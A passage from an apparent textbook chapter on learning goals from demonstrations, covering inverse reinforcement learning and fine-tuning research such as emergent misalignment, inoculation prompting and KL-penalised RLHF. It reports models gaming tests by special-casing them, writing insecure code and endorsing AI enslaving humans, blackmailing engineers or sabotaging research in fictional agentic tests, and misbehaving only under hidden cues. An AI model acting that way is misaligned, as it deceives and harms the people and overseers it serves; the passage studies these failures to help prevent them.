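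All five rows predict the same behaviour, but a machine that maximised the last reward would clear the shelves. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to quantify the danger. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward compatible with the behaviour makes its *regret* (the shortfall from the best achievable return) at least half the worst possible regret.

Choosing the simplest compatible pair does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives π, so the shortest program for π can't be much longer than the shortest program for a pair. The three degenerate pairs in the middle of the table can be built from π with a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the shortest compatible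 pairs. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so the sensible pair and its opposite are almost equally simple. Both results require a programming language in which operations like negation and finding a maximum are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character.

Their argument that a preference for simplicity would favour a degenerate pair over the sensible one also requires the sensible pair to be noticeably longer, which they offer only as a conjecture. In support, they point out that the sensible pair has to specify every human bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational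 also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. People have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. If something like a reward and a planner drives people's actions, the sensible pair might itself be that shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The same form of argument would also count against simple laws in physics, since a bare list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature and their starting conditions. Few physicists would give up the laws for that reason. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the sensible pair includes a verdict on which actions were mistakes, and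 the behaviour does not. If no short rule derives those verdicts from the behaviour, they make the pair longer. Nobody has found such a rule, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability. If reversing the sign adds 5 bits, the opposite reward is still about 3% as probable as the correct one, so the prior is a poor safeguard against the worst possible misreading.

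Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the planner is noisily rational. This excludes the other planners in the table, but the accuracy of the inferred reward then depends on whether people are noisily rational.

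### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People's mistakes have patterns. If the remote control lags and the designer always swings wide round a crate, a learner that expects random errors will conclude that the designer wants to keep away from crates. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data:

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
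|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational, taking action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)) | Any pattern of noise, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Q*(s, a) is the best return achievable after taking action a, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The middle row is fairly encouraging, because a designer who errs in odd ways but usually picks the best action still conveys the right goal. This doesn't hold with the lagging remote control, because the designer's most common action near a crate is no longer the best one. None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount or in the assumed effects of actions.

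Those results classify an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so they treat a tiny error the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They found that a small error in the model of behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, because rewards almost as far apart as the scale allows can produce policies that are arbitrarily close.

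This can happen when preferences are weak. Suppose one designer values a parcel on the shelf at 0.01 more than a parcel on the floor, and another values it at 0.01 less. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the first chooses the shelf 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A very slight error in estimating their behaviour is therefore enough to mistake one for the other, even though they want opposite things. It would take a much larger error to misread a designer who chooses the shelf 98% of the time. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, but it does not show how often real demonstrators come close to the bad cases.

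An error in the discount does harm through shaping terms. At the demonstrator's true discount, these terms cancel and have no effect on behaviour, so the designer can't tell from the recordings whether they are present. At a slightly different discount, they no longer cancel exactly. If 1% of a term worth 1,000 is left over at each step, the remaining 10 outweighs the single point for a delivery. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in the discount, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can reach about 0.5, where the two have almost nothing in common. A small error in the assumed effects of actions can do the same. Researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. The designer can avoid some of these failures by restricting the candidate rewards, provided the restricted set still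 contains the true reward. For example, if only one transition between states carries any reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are best.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also begin with a bad case. In any task with continuous actions, for any set of recordings, they can construct a demonstrator who differs very slightly from the assumed model and yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the recordings, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice. Under two assumptions they then prove that

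expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the demonstrator visits. With this guarantee, improving the model of the demonstrator tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

The first assumption is that a single reward fits the recordings best. The second, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. The constant c measures how strongly this holds. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the first assumption and that nobody has shown the second to be typical. The red-shelf recordings violate the first because two rewards fit them equally well. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task that violates the second.

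The theorem's bound is also too loose to give much practical reassurance about the discount. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence D by 2|A|R_max / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the discounts γ₁ and γ₂, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 400. A model that assigns a probability of only 0.01 to an action the demonstrator always takes has a divergence of 4.6, so a bound of 400 excludes almost no models.

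Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In small grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In each case, a small error in the model of the demonstrator produced a small error in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the true demonstrator. They changed the learner's model of the demonstrator in stages, from near-perfect play towards that policy. The inferred reward improved as the model became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

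But the learner in Lunar Lander had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. It was already given the goal of landing there, so it could not infer the shaping terms or reversed goals. The two lines of work suggest that demonstrations from imperfect people are good for filling in a few unknowns in a reward whose form the designer already knows, but much less reliable for inferring a whole reward from scratch.

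Designers can also learn people's biases from data, if they have recordings of people whose goals they already know. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although an equally short route begins by going east. If this person walks east, an observer who assumes only that people take short routes can't tell whether they are going to the store or to work, but an observer who knows the habit guesses work. GRAIL trains a separate policy on recordings for each candidate goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches a new, partial recording.

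GRAIL was tested on simulated agents that made needless turns in a grid world. With six possible goals and 30% of a run observed, the version based on behavioural cloning scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect recognition, against 0.57 for a method that learned a reward-maximising policy for each goal. With two goals and 10% of a run, the cloning version did slightly worse than that method, at 0.80 against 0.83. GRAIL avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because someone has labelled each training recording with its goal, information that behaviour alone does not contain. It recognises goals from a fixed list and does not infer rewards for new ones.

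### Optimising the inferred reward

Once IRL has produced a reward, the robot maximises it, and any mistake becomes something to exploit. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this step with rewards learned from *preferences*, where the training data record which of two runs is better. They did not use demonstrations to fit the reward, but the formula is closely related. The probability that run B beats run A is

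P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

which is the maximum-entropy formula with only two possible runs.

They took three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward and used it to label 52,326 pairs of runs. They fitted a new reward to the labels, trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true one, and compared the two:

| Task | Fitted reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the fitted reward | Success after training on the true reward |
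|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward was higher for the worse policy. On the reaching task, the policy that failed scored 45.0 and the one that succeeded scored 3.4. Training had therefore optimized the reward successfully, and the problem was in the reward itself.

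The feeding robot shows how a reward can be accurate and still fail. In nearly all the runs in the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and actual distances between spoon and mouth fall together. The fitted reward relied on the signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The held-out pairs came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake. Optimisation then took the robot to states that neither set covered.

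Extra inputs made the policy worse, as the brake light did in behavioural cloning. On the reaching task, the fitted reward also took in the robot's joint angles and velocities, which don't affect the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy but only slightly improved the fitted reward's accuracy on held-out data. Across the experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong link between that accuracy and the resulting policy's performance.

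Maximum-entropy IRL has some protection against this failure because its Z sums over every possible run rather than only the two being compared. If a reward gave a high score to moving the spoon behind the head, the formula would predict that demonstrators often do so. They don't, so the recordings would be improbable under that reward, and training would move away from it. But this check covers only runs that are possible in the environment where people gave the demonstrations, so a reward that passes it in one storeroom can still give a high score to absurd behavior in another.

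### Inverse reward design

A hand-written reward is also evidence of what its designer wants, even if it is wrong. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which applies the logic of IRL to the act of writing a reward. They assume that the designer had particular training environments in mind and chose a rule that produces good behaviour there:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × return), where the return is what the intended reward gives to the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environments

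Bayes' rule then uses the written reward to assign a probability to each possible intended reward. Suppose the designer had in mind storerooms without puddles, and the written reward does not mention puddles. The written reward produces the same behaviour in those rooms whether the designer values a puddle at −10, 0 or +10, so the probabilities of those values do not change. The red-shelf calculation worked the same way, with recordings instead of a written reward. A robot that took the written reward literally would treat the missing value as zero and drive through puddles.

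Knowing that it is uncertain helps the robot only if it also acts cautiously. If crossing the puddle is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will cross to save one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for unfavourable possibilities, which makes it go round the puddle but also round harmless things that are new to it, such as a doormat.

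Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's rule works in the training environments. The parcel loop violates this assumption because it arises in the room the designer wrote the rule for. Under the formula, the designer would be most likely to write that rule if they wanted parcels lifted off and put back, so the inference would shift towards the conclusion that the designer wants the loop.

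## Demonstrations as training data for language models

Training a language model on demonstrations can also go wrong when the examples fit more than one explanation, even though the training has no step for inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

Developers first train a language model to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any document in the voice of almost any kind of writer. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model further on prompts paired with example replies, using the cloning loss. Developers use supervised fine-tuning to turn a base model into a chat assistant, and companies use it to teach an existing assistant a narrow job.

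Example replies have many traits, and the designer usually wants the model to learn only some of them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) took short maths questions, rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts too. Nothing in the examples showed whether the model was meant to learn the Spanish or the capitals, or whether it should use either only for mathematics.

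Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how such ambiguities resolve. Treat the model as a mixture of speakers, where speaker k has weight w_k, and suppose that fine-tuning re-weights the speakers by how well each one predicts the example replies:

new weight of speaker k ∝ w_k × Π P(y_i | x_i, k), multiplied over all examples i

Here x_i is a prompt and y_i is the reply to it. If a careful assistant would write code with security holes 5% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time, each reply containing such code multiplies the odds that a malicious assistant wrote the replies by 16. If those odds start at 1 to 999, three such replies raise them to about 4 to 1.

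A third speaker, who is helpful in everything except code, might predict the flawed replies just as well as the malicious one. More code examples could not then distinguish the two speakers, just as recordings from the red-shelf room could not distinguish the two rewards. Which speaker is favored would depend on how much weight each had before fine-tuning. Real training uses gradient descent and does not carry out this calculation, but experiments can test whether a model learns a narrow trait or a broad one when narrow examples fit both.

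### Insecure code and its side effects

The best-known answer comes from an experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described in February 2025 and extended in *Nature* a year later. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help, and the reply is code with a security hole and no comment or warning.

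After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out tasks, as expected. It also gave harmful answers unrelated to code, writing that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm, discarding incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. A developer who tries out a dataset on a small, cheap model could therefore miss the problem.

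Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They compared it with three controls:

- Training on secure code did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests produced a model that complied with them, but without the broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.
- Training on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes, did not produce it either.

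In the third control, the replies contain the same code as in the main experiment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The prompts differ, which changes what the code suggests about the assistant. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. This is consistent with the mixture picture, because when a user asks for insecure code, a helpful speaker and a malicious one are about equally likely to write it, so the examples barely change the odds between them.

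A second dataset contained only number sequences. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 sequences contained many numbers such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on them also produced misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had a format similar to the training prompts. Numbers generated without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

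Other groups have since found emergent misalignment, at rates of up to 40%, after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Most of these datasets are at least partly machine-written. When one group trained a model on incorrect answers written by people, it also became broadly misaligned, but much of its misbehaviour was accompanied by incoherence.

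Stopping training early does not look like a fix. Betley and colleagues checked a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 training steps. Before step 40, the models trained on secure and insecure code already differed in the security of the code they wrote, and from about step 40 onwards they also differed on the misalignment tests. Skill at the narrow task kept improving after that, so a designer who stops before the misalignment appears gives up some of that skill.

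Such a model may not have learned a goal at all. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. It isn't gaming either, since the model gets no score for praising Nazis. Demonstrations can therefore fail in a distinct way, by changing a model's conduct in areas the designer never meant to affect.

### Demonstrations of gaming

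*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that training on examples of gaming harmless tasks also led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere, so the effect is not limited to examples that can hurt someone, as insecure code can. Tan and colleagues reproduced the result on GPT-4.1. They also trained on the matching control data, which are very similar examples without the gaming, and found no emergent misalignment, so the gaming must account for the difference. A developer who fine-tunes on recorded solutions and overlooks the gamed ones may cause misalignment more serious than extra gaming.

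Tan and colleagues then built a dataset with no cheating in it either. Users ask about taste in art, music and literature, and the assistant gives unpopular answers, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers also showed some emergent misalignment, while a version trained on popular tastes did not. So examples can cause misalignment without containing anything wrong, which makes it hard for a designer to screen them by looking for bad behaviour.

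Screening can fail for another reason, which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, demonstrated with examples whose final answers were all honest. They used programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which they counted as a hack. The procedure was:

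1. Tell GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that requires special-casing. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem, keep honest ones, and remove any remaining hacks with the help of a language-model judge and manual checks. This left 146 examples.
3. Delete the instruction that encouraged hacking, and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions.
4. Test the model on held-out problems of exactly the same kind.

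The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the encouraging instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made hacking rarer.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Of the written reasoning in the examples, half mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the reasoning discusses building a workaround for the incorrect test expectations before the correct program appears. The filter checked only the final program, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole reply, including any reasoning about cheating.

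Another candidate explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden patterns in text written by a closely related model. Azarbal and colleagues tested this by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. But every model ended up hacking more when the training prompts left out the instruction than when they included it. Hidden patterns are therefore unlikely to fully explain the hacking. Training on the programs with the reasoning removed would be a more direct test, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers who proposed it.

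One reader also suspected that filtering had removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving those where a model talks about hacking without doing it. Azarbal and colleagues answered that sampling ten solutions per problem often let them keep an honest one even where hacks were common. Another reader disputed their claim that the honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The prompts used for training on hacks had kept the instruction to hack, which probably lowered the rate of hacking that this training produced. The result also comes from only one task and a variant of it, and Azarbal and colleagues say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today. It does show that demonstrations with correct final answers can still fail to teach honest behaviour, even when the test problems resemble the training problems.

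### Has the speaker changed?

One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning changes the kind of speaker the model's replies resemble. Pretraining text includes the words of helpful experts, liars, trolls and villains, and a model that predicts this text well can imitate all of them. Training on flawed code without a warning would then move the model away from the helpful assistant and towards someone who would write such code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* sets out a similar theory for AI assistants, partly to explain why they behave in human-like ways without developers having to instil this.

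Researchers have looked for such speakers inside the models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many *features*, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found one feature in GPT-4o that steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data and, among prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to those that try to change the assistant's character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code.

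Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public parameters. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62%, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination.

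This is good evidence that persona features can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through them, because a feature can produce an effect without being its usual cause. The 62% figure is also a maximum.

Evidence from base models supports the idea that the bad speakers come from pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder on insecure code and found more misalignment than in the version that had already been through assistant training, so the problem doesn't depend on a quirk of that training. However, the base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web application, where it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

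Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, whereas a new speaker ought to speak the same way everywhere. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get bad answers, so part of the pattern was already there. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no convincing case. We would expect this if the broad trait is easier to learn than the narrow one.

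Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found sharper contrasts. They mixed the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. An earlier result, which Betley and colleagues cite, had suggested that such mixing prevents emergent misalignment unless at least 75% of the code examples are insecure. Dubiński and colleagues put the usual eight questions to their models in two ways, once as they stood and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

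| Questions and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, any share up to 90% | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment when tested in the Python format. Mixing insecure code with other data had taught them to misbehave in some contexts and not others. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a fishing trip replaced the boring road trip in one question, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Further training does not reliably remove the problem. After 10,000 examples of good chat, models first trained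 on insecure code could pass the ordinary tests and still misbehave on prompts with hints of code.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn *conditional personas*, different characters that appear under different cues. This fits the data, but if the word "fishing" can trigger a change of persona, the theory can't predict how a model will behave in a new setting unless it also specifies which cues matter. The taste for out-of-tune recorder solos is also hard for the theory to explain, since few villains in fiction share it. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still detects malign intent in answers expressing that taste. A defender could instead say that any departure from the usual assistant persona weakens it, but then almost any odd dataset would confirm the theory.

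### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The control in which users requested insecure code suggests a remedy. If unrequested bad behaviour changes the model broadly, the designer can add a request for it to the training prompts. Tan and colleagues and, independently, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed this into a general technique. It has three steps:

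1. Identify the trait in the training replies that the model should not pick up.
2. Add a sentence to each training prompt that asks for the trait or describes the assistant as having it, and leave the replies unchanged.
3. Fine-tune as usual, then use the model without the sentence.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the technique works by making the replies less surprising to the model. Suppose the model gives a flawed reply a probability of 0.05 without the added sentence and 0.8 with it. The loss on that reply is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, without the sentence and −log 0.8, or about 0.22, with it. Adding the sentence therefore leaves much less loss for training to reduce, and so less pressure to change the model's general behavior.

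In the Spanish example, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts produced a model that answered in English and often still used capitals. For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on three datasets (insecure code, gaming, and unpopular tastes), which nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the added sentence, so inoculating a model against malice does not stop it from writing insecure code.

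Wichers and colleagues tried to reduce the narrow behaviour itself. They fine-tuned a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, then checked the results on two hidden tests. When the training prompts asked for this cheating, the model learned to cheat less and solved more problems correctly than when they did not. Two of the four requests they tried left the model better than before training. Although it saw no honest solutions, it could still learn from the cheating ones how to follow instructions and write valid code. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and use.

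Inoculation can also help with misleading cues like the brake light. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score and all other reviews had low scores. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the false rule in the training prompts restored most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading data.

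The meaning of the added sentence matters. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, a prompt describing the code as often containing subtle errors prevented the broad misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Wichers and colleagues found that the sentences that produced the most bad behaviour before training tended to protect best against it when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. A designer can therefore use this test to choose among candidate sentences without training a model on each one.

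One of their results fits the proposed mechanism poorly. None of the requests made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet some worked well on it. Those requests might have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to appear in the samples, but the researchers did not establish this.

Small changes in wording can matter. In an experiment on sycophancy about maths answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. The designer must also know about the bad trait in advance, which is difficult when the examples look harmless, such as a list of musical tastes. Early tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

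The more serious limit is that inoculated models can still be misaligned when a prompt contains certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models on three datasets and found no misalignment in ordinary use. Misalignment returned when a prompt contained the inoculating sentence, or resembled it in form but had a harmless or even opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already seen misaligned answers after the instruction "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues also retested Betley and colleagues' third control, in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples was significantly misaligned when the test questions contained similar cues, so the original control had understated the misalignment.

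Both papers that introduced inoculation tested it only in supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the model writes its own training replies and these include written reasoning. When they imitated each of these two conditions in fine-tuning, hidden misalignment fell but did not disappear. Inoculation still reduces bad behaviour overall, even when the cue is present, but a developer who checks an inoculated model only with ordinary questions may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

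### Good conduct, with reasons

The effects of good examples might spread as widely as those of bad ones. One reader of the perfect-labels experiment noted that its method of generating replies under a prompt, deleting the prompt and training on the replies might also instil good behaviour, but had never seen anyone try it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried something very close to this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

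Their starting point was a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model acting on its own as an agent has a goal and can advance it by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in 22% of runs. The researchers generated many similar scenarios, kept only replies in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned on them. They then compared this with other kinds of demonstration:

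| Demonstrations used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, best version | about 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action, in scenarios very similar to the tests, made surprisingly little difference. To get replies with more reasoning for a second set of examples, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Comparisons with equal numbers of examples gave similar results,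 so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

Together with the perfect-labels experiment, this suggests that training on the same final action can have different effects depending on the reasoning that accompanies it. In the perfect-labels experiment, honest programs were paired with thoughts of cheating, and the model cheated more. When good conduct was paired with good reasons, the model misbehaved less.

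The last row of the table is the best evidence of how far the effect can reach. In those examples, the assistant only advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools. Training on the advice examples nevertheless worked as well on the tests as training on a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled them, and it gave better results on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to a test can also improve the test result without solving the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

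Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiments do not fully separate the two. As a final step, Claude rewrote each advice reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

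Another approach changes the model before it sees any demonstrations. In the mixture picture, it changes the speakers' initial weights, which decide the outcome when the examples fit several speakers equally well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They believe that Claude 4 had fallen back on expectations from its pretraining data, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Anthropic has also proposed *model spec midtraining*, which trains the model on documents explaining the intended principles after pretraining and before fine-tuning. The hypothesis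 is that demonstrations alone do not settle how the model should generalise.

In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Agents trained on mazes can also carry an unwanted goal into later stages of training, so persistence is only desirable when the earlier training taught something good.

All these results come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and they do not fully understand why the methods work. They also do not claim that demonstrations of good conduct would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if later reinforcement learning encourages it.

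## Using demonstrations to limit how far a reward is optimised

A cloned policy isn't trained on a reward, so it can't learn to exploit one, but its training also doesn't push it to do better than its demonstrator. Developers of language models usually first train a model to imitate demonstrations, typically by supervised fine-tuning. They then train it by reinforcement learning on a reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitating policy. The demonstrations no longer have to convey the whole goal, because they are used to keep the model close to behaviour for which the reward is a reasonable guide.

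### The KL penalty

The most common use is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model fitted to people's preferences between replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), averaged over prompts x

Here y is a reply sampled from the policy π, π₀ is the imitating policy (or *base policy*), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

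KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all replies y

The divergence measures how easy the policies π and π₀ are to tell apart. It is the amount of evidence, on average, that a reply from π gives that it came from π and not π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If π always gives a reply that π₀ gives once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence is about 10 nats. If π₀ never gives that reply, the divergence is infinite.

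According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still use this penalty as of 2026. It keeps the policy's replies close to the kinds that people judged to train the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that it also keeps them close to fluent language.

The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the objective's derivative to zero:

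π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes KL-penalised RL as an update by Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The formula also applies to the delivery robot if y is a whole run. Suppose the cloned policy delivers cleanly in 90% of runs, clips the shelf in 10%, and falls into the parcel loop once in a million runs. The written reward gives 1 for a clean delivery, 0 for a clipped one and 41 for the loop. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

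| Penalty weight β | Clean delivery | Clips the shelf | Parcel loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no reward | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 4.5% | 38.9% |
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

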